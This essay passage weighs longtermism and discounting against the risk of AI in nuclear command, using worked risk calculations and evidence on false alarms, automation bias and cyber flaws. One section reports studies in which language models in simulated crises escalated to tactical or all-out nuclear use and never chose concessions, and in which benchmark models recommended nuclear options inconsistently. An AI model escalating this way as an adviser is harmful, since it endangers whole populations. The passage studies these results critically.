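Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger version in *The case for strong longtermism*. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. They give about a hundred trillion as a plausible estimate of how many people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than 10,000 for each person alive today.

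The effects of most actions fade, so large numbers alone don't prove the case. Greaves and MacAskill therefore concentrate on states of the world that tend to persist once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and a lasting tyranny is another. Their argument might be extended to a nuclear command system that nobody could remove, if it lasted long enough.

Pettigrew illustrates how the size of the future can dominate a decision. A donation with a 90 per cent chance of saving ten children from malaria, each of whom would live another 70 years, adds an expected 630 years of life. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion adds an expected 9,000 years or so. A donor who decides by adding up expected years of life should therefore choose the second donation and let the children die.

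Pettigrew questions this argument. Efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one slightly more likely, because they may prolong the future without making it happy. Expected value can still favour these efforts. But most people are averse to risk and give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and Pettigrew argues that moral decisions should reflect this. If the aversion is strong enough, it is better to hasten extinction than to prevent it. He expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it. A longtermist can treat his argument as a reason to work against lasting tyranny as well as extinction.

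Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism rests on a small set of risks and choices. Decisions about nuclear command are plausibly among those choices, so the case for counting their distant effects can succeed even if longtermism is a poor guide to most other decisions.

### Discounting

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit or harm counts for less than the same one today. Economists usually build it from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

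r = δ + ηg

- *r* is the discount rate for money or consumption.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the amount by which well-being counts for less each year only because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar. If η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.
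- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

The ηg part is fairly uncontroversial, because if our descendants are richer than we are, another dollar will do them less good. The dispute is mostly about δ, and the best-known disagreement was over climate change. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, used a δ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 per cent, giving a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent.

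Ramsey thought δ should be zero. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands of people, who would have been born whether he checked it or not. The delay doesn't seem to make his neglect less serious. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, claim more generally that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. If δ is even 5 per cent a year, one death today outweighs a hundred million deaths 400 years from now.

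Nordhaus wanted the whole discount rate to match the returns people demand when they save and invest, because he thought governments should respect their citizens' preferences. Those returns are a reasonable guide to whether a bridge is a better investment than a factory, but a poor guide to how much other people's deaths matter. My impatience about my own money doesn't entitle me to discount your life, and people not yet born don't trade in the market. The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that without some pure time preference, the living would have to save an intolerable share of their income. Parfit answered that in that case we should limit the sacrifice directly and not pretend that later suffering matters less.

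Both sides accept the possibility that later people won't exist as a reason for a small δ. Stern's 0.1 per cent stood for the yearly chance of extinction. In a survey of about 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median δ was 0.5 per cent and the most common answer was zero.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent. A government installs an AI system that filters out false alarms, and the risk falls to 0.4 per cent for 20 years. Meanwhile, commanders on all sides get used to faster warnings and leave less and less time for people to review them. After year 20, the risk rises to 0.7 per cent and stays there.

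If war can start at any time rather than once a year, the formula for cumulative risk becomes 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718 and *H* is the annual risk added up over the years. Without the system, *H* is 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 after 20 years and 0.50 after a century. With the system, *H* is 0.004 × 20 = 0.08 after 20 years, and the remaining 80 years add 0.007 × 80 = 0.56, for a total of 0.64. If the government removes the system at year 20 and the annual risk returns to 0.5 per cent, those 80 years add 0.40, for a total of 0.48.

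| | No AI system | System kept | System removed at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* after 20 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Cumulative risk over 20 years | 9.5 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| *H* after 100 years | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Cumulative risk over 100 years | 39.3 per cent | 47.3 per cent | 38.1 per cent |

If the government keeps the system, its advantage lasts until year 30, when *H* is 0.15 either way. After that, war is more likely to have happened with the system than without it.

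To include discounting, treat a war as one fixed loss, *L*, whenever it comes. At a discount rate of *r*, a war in year *t* counts as *L* × e^(−*rt*). Multiply this by the chance that war comes at that moment, and add up the results over an unlimited future. With a constant annual risk *p*, the expected loss is *L* × *p*/(*p* + *r*). Without the system, it is therefore:

*L* × 0.005/(0.005 + *r*)

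With the system, the calculation has two parts. Let *k* = e^(−20 × (0.004 + *r*)), which combines the chance of reaching year 20 without a war with the discount that applies by then. The expected loss is:

*L* × [(1 − *k*) × 0.004/(0.004 + *r*) + *k* × 0.007/(0.007 + *r*)]

The first part covers the 20 safer years and the second everything after them. Setting the two losses equal gives *r* ≈ 0.049. The system therefore looks worse at a discount rate below about 4.9 per cent and better above it. The table gives each expected loss as a share of the loss from a war today:

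| Discount rate | No AI system | System kept | System removed at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per cent (Stern) | 26.3 per cent | 30.0 per cent | 25.1 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 14.3 per cent | 15.4 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| 4.9 per cent | 9.3 per cent | 9.3 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
| 5.5 per cent (Nordhaus) | 8.3 per cent | 8.2 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| 7 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

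At Stern's discount rate the sum comes out against keeping the system, and at Nordhaus's it comes out narrowly in favour, although the risks are the same. But both rates are for consumption, and most of the loss in a nuclear war is deaths. Growth makes a dollar less valuable to later people without making their lives less valuable. Economists who put a money value on preventing a death usually let that value rise with income, which can cancel much or all of the ηg part of the discount rate. If only δ remains, even Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent is far below the 4.9 per cent above which the sum favours keeping the system. A war would also make the survivors poorer, so *g* could turn negative, and later losses of consumption would then count for more.

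The method fails for a different reason at a discount rate of exactly zero. War is eventually certain in all three cases, so the expected loss is always *L*, and delaying the war by a century appears to gain nothing. Somebody who refuses to discount should count the years of peace instead. The average wait for a war is 200 years without the system, about 151 years with it, and about 204 years if it is removed at year 20.

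### When the danger never ends

Longtermists tend to believe that the danger to humanity is high, and they infer that reducing it is enormously valuable. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this inference fails if the danger will stay high. Suppose that every century is equally good and carries the same risk of extinction, and that we could remove all the risk from this one. At the end of the century, humanity would face the same dangerous future it faces now. We would have gained one century, which is worth a great deal but far less than the billion years in Pettigrew's illustration.

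The same holds in the worked example, where the risk is nuclear war rather than extinction. Cutting the risk by a fifth for 20 years and then removing the system adds only about four years to an average wait of 200 years before a war. A permanent cut is worth much more, because permanently halving a constant risk doubles the wait. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the case for temporary gains in safety but not for lasting ones, and it does not weaken the case against a government system that permanently raises the risk.

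Longtermists can reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, which Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". If humanity gets through it, the risk will fall to almost nothing and a very long future becomes likely. This would greatly strengthen the case for the AI system. If states were sure to dismantle their arsenals in year 20, the later rise to 0.7 per cent would never happen, and the system's early reduction of 1.8 percentage points would protect everything that followed. But longtermists have to show that the danger will end. Thorstad examined the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom or settlements on other planets, and found them too weak. Rendall likewise doubts that the risk of nuclear war will fall steadily.

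### What governments could justify without longtermism

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments mostly don't need longtermism, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation already justifies spending far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, a programme that cut its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 100,000 lives, worth roughly $1 trillion. Voters could support such a programme without caring about people in the distant future.

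Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists should prefer this standard in politics. Strong longtermism could require extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and a democratic government can't impose these sacrifices on citizens who reject the theory. They expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk by almost as much. They leave longtermism a smaller role in projects such as refuges, which help future generations more than the living. Governments could fund these projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

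This answers much of the worry about public opinion, but it works best for measures that lower the risk both now and later. The system in the worked example lowers the risk now but raises it later. On the same assumptions, it would save an expected 1.8 million American lives over 20 years, and an analysis of only people alive today would probably approve it. A government in this position has to decide how much weight to give people not yet born.

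### Effects nobody can foresee

Some critics think nobody can do these sums, because nobody knows the distant effects of any action. If you hold up traffic for a minute, you may change when some couple conceives a child, and so change every generation after them. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves consequentialists clueless about almost every choice. Greaves replied that in many cases this ignorance doesn't matter. Holding up traffic is no more likely to lead to a tyrant's birth than to prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

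Greaves thought the difficulty more serious when there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Military AI fits that description, because nobody knows whether fewer false alarms or shorter human review will matter more in 2080. In the worked example, the system would slightly lower the cumulative risk over a century if the later annual risk were 0.52 per cent instead of 0.7, but would slightly raise it at 0.53 per cent. Nobody can measure the annual risk of nuclear war precisely enough to distinguish between 0.52 and 0.53 per cent.

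Greaves and MacAskill discuss cluelessness in their paper and still think the case for longtermism holds. They argue that avoiding extinction is a better target than most because its effects last and are fairly clearly good, at least to people who expect the future to be good on balance. This argument helps with deciding whether to prevent a large nuclear war, but much less with choosing between two warning systems that might each prevent one.

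But ignorance is a reason to keep choices open. In the worked example, removing the system at year 20 gives the best result at every discount rate in the table, and would do so for any later risk above 0.5 per cent. If the risk turned out to have fallen, the government could keep the system. Officials would first have to work out whether the risk had risen or fallen, and 20 years without a war would give them very little evidence.

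### What the total could demand of the living

Nye objected that counting everyone still to come would let future generations tyrannise the present one. Utilitarians may not be able to use Rendall's reply, which appeals to distributive justice, but they have others. Many ways of helping later people also help the living, as Shulman and Thornley show. A consequentialist about value can also hold that the option with the highest total is best, but that morality does not require people to ruin their lives to bring it about.

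McMahan suggested changing what goes into the total by treating the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values and giving quality priority. He thought that below a certain quality of life, no increase in numbers could make up for a further decline. On this view, the living need not impoverish everyone to make room for trillions more people. The view is less helpful in a choice between two dangers, because the total could still come out in favour of accepting a limited war soon to avoid a much larger one later, and McMahan's rule would not obviously forbid it.

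The Scientific American opinion column *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* argues that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* gives too much attention to AI and too little to militarism. It acknowledges that MacAskill discusses war between great powers, but argues that militarism makes other problems worse, because preparations for war take more than $2 trillion a year that could go towards fighting poverty and disease, and because military funding shapes AI research.

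This criticism does not count against the method, since Parfit, Schell and McMahan all made their arguments about nuclear war, and the sum does not favour AI over war. It is stronger as a criticism of priorities. If rivalry between states makes governments field AI before they understand it, anyone who studies only the AI will underestimate the risk. AI and war are also hard to separate in nuclear command.

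### Who gains and who pays

A favourable total can still be unfair. In the worked example, the system cuts the chance of war during the first 20 years from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent, but raises the chance that war comes in the following 80 years from 29.8 to 39.6 per cent. At Nordhaus's discount rate, the total slightly favours the system, mainly because the harm comes late, and the people who suffer that harm had no say in the rate.

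Even without discounting, the system slightly improves the century's total if the later annual risk is 0.52 per cent. Everyone alive after year 20 would still run a higher risk each year than under the old arrangement, because the people before them wanted a lower one. In return, they are a little more likely to inherit an undamaged world, since the system raises the chance of reaching year 20 without a war from 90.5 to 92.3 per cent. The total doesn't show whether that is fair compensation.

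A consequentialist can answer part of the objection by giving extra weight to the losses of the people who are worst off. This would count heavily against a policy that left survivors in ruins. But the extra weighting still ignores consent and whether those who benefited could have spared the others with little sacrifice.

If the government removes the system at year 20, the conflict disappears, because the total improves and nobody runs a higher annual risk than before. Even at Nordhaus's rate, being able to remove the system is worth about five times as much as installing a system that nobody can remove. But to keep that option, the government would have to pay to maintain equipment and skills that officers hardly ever used during the 20 good years, mostly for the benefit of people who were still at school or not yet born.

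## What AI does to the risk of nuclear war, and how long the harm would last

The worked examples so far assumed an annual risk of nuclear war, and in one of them a change of a hundredth of a percentage point reversed the answer. Researchers have tried to estimate the real risk by splitting the path to war into steps, modelling false alarms and asking experts.

### Estimates of the annual risk

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published an estimate of the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and one of the three did, which gives a chance of a third. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead somebody to use a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that this would grow into full-scale war also at 10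 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four numbers gives an annual risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. The first two numbers rest on very few events, and the last two are guesses.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled a different route to nuclear war in 2013, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They combined the known rate of false alarms with estimates of how likely leaders would be to launch in response. They put the probability of such a war at between a few hundredths of a per cent and several per cent a year.

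In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear specialists to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5 per cent. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a median of 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, those answers come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

The highest of these figures is more than a hundred times the lowest, and they count different events, so averaging them would make little sense. The years without nuclear war since 1949 don't narrow the range much, and they don't help distinguish smaller differences. If AI cut the annual risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, the world would have to go about 2,300 years without nuclear war before that record was ten times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

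Near misses add some information, but governments keep many of them secret, and people disagree about how to interpret the rest. A false alarm that officers caught can be seen as a narrow escape or as evidence that the checks work. Working out how AI changes the risk therefore requires examining each step that could lead to war separately.

### False alarms and the Petrov case

False alarms were common in the Cold War. A US Senate report counted 147 in the eighteen months to June 1980 that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way.

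Stanislav Petrov faced one of the false alarms that were hardest to dismiss. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and the computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile exhaust.

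He later explained that he doubted a war would start with only five missiles, that he knew engineers had rushed the satellites into service, and that the ground radars had not confirmed a launch. He said he was never certain the alarm was false. He had no authority to launch anything, and some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have acted on satellite data alone, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war.

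A machine in his place would have needed information about what a real American attack would look like, a way to allow for a sensor fault nobody had seen before, and an estimate of how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. Suppose a satellite wrongly reports an attack on one night in a thousand and never misses a real one. If the chance of an attack that night was one in a million, the warning raises it to only about one in a thousand. If the two countries are in a crisis and the chance was already one in a hundred, the same warning raises it to about 91 per cent. A program that measures only how closely the signal resembles a missile would treat both nights the same way.

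Feeding political news into the program might have made things worse in 1983, because relations between Moscow and Washington were terrible. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov's rule of thumb could also fail, because an adversary might one day attack with five missiles.

AI should do better with faults that people already understand. Soviet engineers later checked the satellites' reports against data from a satellite in a different orbit, and software could make many such comparisons at once. In June 1980 a faulty chip in an American warning computer made screens show incoming missiles, and their number kept changing in a way that no real attack would produce. A program trained to spot broken equipment could probably have flagged the fault quickly.

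Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that better data processing is less useful against an adversary with a small arsenal, because a small attack produces less data. They also warn that machine learning is opaque and could make errors that a system of fixed rules would not. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among the benefits of AI and inadvertent escalation among its dangers. Both effects are plausible, but no public test results from a nuclear warning system show which is larger.

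### Time to decide

Software can change how people divide the time before a missile arrives, though not how long the missile takes. If there are 15 minutes to respond and officers spend eight of them assessing the warning, a program that assesses it in three leaves the President 12 minutes instead of seven. He loses the extra five minutes only if somebody brings the deadline forward, for instance by planning to launch earlier or by building weapons that arrive sooner.

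In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. He worries that commanders under pressure will get a list of options written by an algorithm that omits the more creative ones.

The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and regulators added automatic pauses to trading. After a nuclear exchange, people would have no such chance to correct the system. The comparison supports the fear of automated systems reacting to each other, but it has little relevance to software that only speeds up the assessment and leaves the launch decision to people.

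### Automation bias

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. Officers might trust a machine's missile warning in the same way.

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency more systematically by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore leave an officer more exposed to automation bias than no course. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures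 with nothing at stake, whereas a watch officer works in a team with strict procedures.

In a good warning system, automation bias is also hard to distinguish from sensible trust. Petrov had reason to doubt his satellites because they were new. An officer whose software has been right for twenty years has much less reason to doubt it, and she would almost always be correct to believe it. The bias becomes dangerous in the rare case when the software is wrong in a way nobody has seen before.

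Officers who have seen many false alarms may make the opposite mistake and start to ignore real warnings. A program that removed most of the false alarms could restore their attention. A state that trusts its warning system may also feel less need to put its forces on alert in a crisis.

### Finding submarines

AI could make submarines easier to find, and so less likely to survive a first strike, by combining faint clues from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that submarines could be detected despite progress in hiding them.

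An attacker would need to find all of a country's patrolling missile submarines at about the same time. If it had a 90 per cent chance of tracking each one, independently of the others, it would have a 66 per cent chance of tracking four at once but only a 35 per cent chance of tracking ten. Britain normally keeps a single missile submarine on patrol, so it would be far more vulnerable than the United States. But a breakthrough might expose every submarine of the same design, which would make large fleets less safe than this calculation suggests.

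AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in a 2023 book that states could use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors with decoys and false data, which would make a disarming strike harder to plan.

The risk of nuclear war can rise if a government merely fears losing its submarines, because it may then plan to launch sooner, build more warheads or give junior officers the authority to launch. Kimball also warns that states could use AI-enabled targeting against nuclear infrastructure on land and so provoke a nuclear response. He says India carried out an attack of this kind on Pakistan in 2025, although India has denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site.

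### Threats that a computer would carry out

AI could also raise the risk by making nuclear threats more useful. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear state may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would bring destruction on their own country. That prospect would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected people to take a threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out. They chose Russia for their test, partly because the Soviet Union had built a partly automated launch system, Perimeter.

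Schwartz and Horowitz presented two versions of a scenario to two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

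| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 per cent either way |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

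The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or that they found it easier to justify backing down to voters. In an August commentary on the study, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), they wrote that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That fits the first public sample, but neither of the other two samples showed both effects.

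Everyone in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, but in a real crisis nobody could easily check whether Russia had switched such a system on. The experiment measures how tempting automation might be to a state that wants to coerce others, not how often the system would fail.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected the coercing state to gain credibility immediately but suffer for it later, when frightened neighbours spent more on defence. But they found no increase in support for military spending in the public samples. If the same were true in practice, an aggressive government would have even less reason to hold back, although later generations would inherit whatever system it built.

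### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. The models they used are now obsolete. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

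In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports 21 matches of a more elaborate game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told.

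Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games, and that both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts in 95 per cent. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of the research, gives the same figure for threats of nuclear strikes. Twenty games out of 21 is 95 per cent, so the figure may be right for more than one of these, but threatening a nuclear strike is very different from carrying one out.

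All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, early in a match. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

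Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. But he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenario. The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few games.

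Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among the firms developing planning software based on language models for the American military.

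In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in under 2 per cent. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, shuffling the options each time, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others.

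How often the models chose a nuclear option depended more on which state they were advising than on the wording. They chose one in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and brought up a strategic nuclear strike clearly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could not say whether any of these rates was unusually high.

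Nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's answers, partly because each game involved many decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because hostility builds up over a game and Payne's models were competing to win.

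### From a game to an adviser

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about nuclear war. Militaries run war games to learn how people make decisions under pressure, and a game between two language models has no people in it. They also think the models escalate because of the text they are trained on. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in that training text.

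They are right that the games do not predict what a president would do. The games also do not predict how a particular military system would behave, because a government would give the model its own instructions and documents. Drinkall expresses the same reservation about his experiments, in which all three models chose some civilian targets. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He expects models to influence human strategists by advising them. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also argues that AI's main effect is in how it helps people think about escalation.

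For officials using AI models as advisers, the most useful finding is probably that the models' answers are inconsistent. Two officers who ask the same model the same question might receive different recommendations, one nuclear and one conventional, and neither would know unless they compared answers. An official can guard against this by running the question several times, but that would not catch a model that is consistently wrong. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

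To learn whether AI advice raises the risk of war, researchers would have to compare the decisions of experienced officials who receive it with those of officials who don't. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models work together. In the incident with the Chinese ship, the reported danger came from an analyst and a chatbot producing a false claim that others believed, and a game between two models cannot reproduce that.

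### How long the damage would last

In a nuclear war, burning cities would send up soot, and some of it could reach the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. It would then block sunlight for years and cool the surface, an effect known as nuclear winter.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known recent estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran climate, crop and fishery models for wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and assumed that countries would stop trading food. In the largest case, a war between the United States and Russia, food production from crops fell by about 90 per cent within a few years, and more than 5 billion people could starve. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

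In these models, most of the soot is gone after about a decade, but other effects last longer. Also in 2022, Cheryl Harrison and colleagues found that after a large war, the ocean surface would take decades to recover and the deep ocean hundreds of years. Arctic sea ice could remain more extensive for even longer.

Critics mostly dispute how much soot would get that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war with 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area contained too little flammable material. The two atomic bombings don't settle the argument, because only the one at Hiroshima caused a firestorm.

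In June 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study requested by Congress on how nuclear war would affect the environment and society. The committee traced these effects from the choice of weapons and targets through fire, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. It found large uncertainties at every stage, particularly in how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and did not endorse any single forecast. It called for more data and systematic comparison of models. The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel, which should report in 2027.

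Rendall's argument about fairness depends on whether the harm would outlast the generation that suffered the war. By Xia and colleagues' figures, a child born thirty years after a large war would live under a clear sky, but in a world that had lost most of its people and probably much of its knowledge and government. Climate models can't show how long societies would take to recover. If Reisner and colleagues are right about regional wars, such a war would leave later generations with much less damage, although the loss of cities and the radioactive contamination would remain.

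AI matters here mainly because it could change the size of the war. An automated reply to a limited attack could burn more cities before leaders had time to stop it. If AI gave leaders better information about the same attack, they might conclude that it was limited and choose a smaller response.

### A temporary change or a lasting one

The positions depend on this evidence in different ways. Someone who thinks security now serves later generations can accept a temporary gain, provided future governments keep finding new ones. The buck-passing argument holds only if the dangers outlast the benefits. A defender of rights has to show only that officials knowingly left a serious and avoidable risk in place. A consequentialist needs to know how long the change in risk lasts and also how large it is, which nobody can say.

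Software that recognises a known cause of false alarms, such as sunlight on high clouds, could lower the risk for as long as the sensors stay in use. An advantage in speed would bring most of its benefit early, and would probably fade before the shorter deadlines did. The advantage could shift more than once between submarines and the sensors used to find them, but if a government built more warheads because it feared for its submarines, those warheads would remain after the submarines were safe again.

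The behaviour of a language model may be the most temporary of all. Jensen and colleagues' results apply only to the versions they tested, and companies replace their models quickly. But military commands often keep equipment for decades, so one might keep using an outdated model, and its behaviour could persist after everyone who tested it is gone.

On balance, AI is most likely to do lasting good through software that catches errors, and lasting harm by changing what people plan for and know how to do. The judgement about harm has weaker support. An officer's skill at reading raw data would fade over a career, but Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed people only once, and Payne and Jensen tested models without people.

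## Which harms from cyber and cognitive AI would outlast us

The damage from most cyberattacks ends within weeks, and people forget most propaganda. If AI only made both more common, nearly all of the harm would fall on people alive today. Future generations would be affected if a harm accumulates from year to year, becomes hard to undo, or is brief but sets off a lasting one, such as a nuclear war.

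### Flaws that later people inherit

A software flaw is a mistake in code that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. The danger ends if the maker publishes a fix, called a patch, and the owners install it. It lasts if somebody who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, or if the owners cannot or do not install the patch.

When a government keeps a software flaw secret so it can exploit it, others can end up exploiting it too. The US National Security Agency built EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years to gather intelligence. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that the tool had probably been stolen, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.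 In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House later estimated had cost $10 billion.

EternalBlue gives the buck-passing argument some support, because the NSA gained intelligence first and strangers were harmed later. But the delay was a few years, and most WannaCry victims could have installed a patch released two months before the attack. A secret flaw endangers people not yet born only if the software is still running in their lifetime.

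In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 tools that exploited secret software flaws. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter of them for more than nine and a half. In a typical stockpile, outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws each year. At that rate, outsiders have a 44 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw within ten years. If AI tripled the yearly rate, the chance would be 85 per cent. Governments would then have less reason to hoard flaws, since rivals would soon find the same ones, but governments might also hurry to use them first.

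Software stays in use much longer in weapons than in offices. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws that earlier testers had reported. The Air Force plans to keep its next land-based nuclear missile, the Sentinel, in service until 2075. A launch officer who is 25 that year will be born in 2050 and may depend on code that programmers are writing now.

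The 19 unrepaired flaws support the rights view more strongly than anything in the EternalBlue story does, because officials knew about a danger and left it in place, and repairing software is rarely an unreasonable burden.

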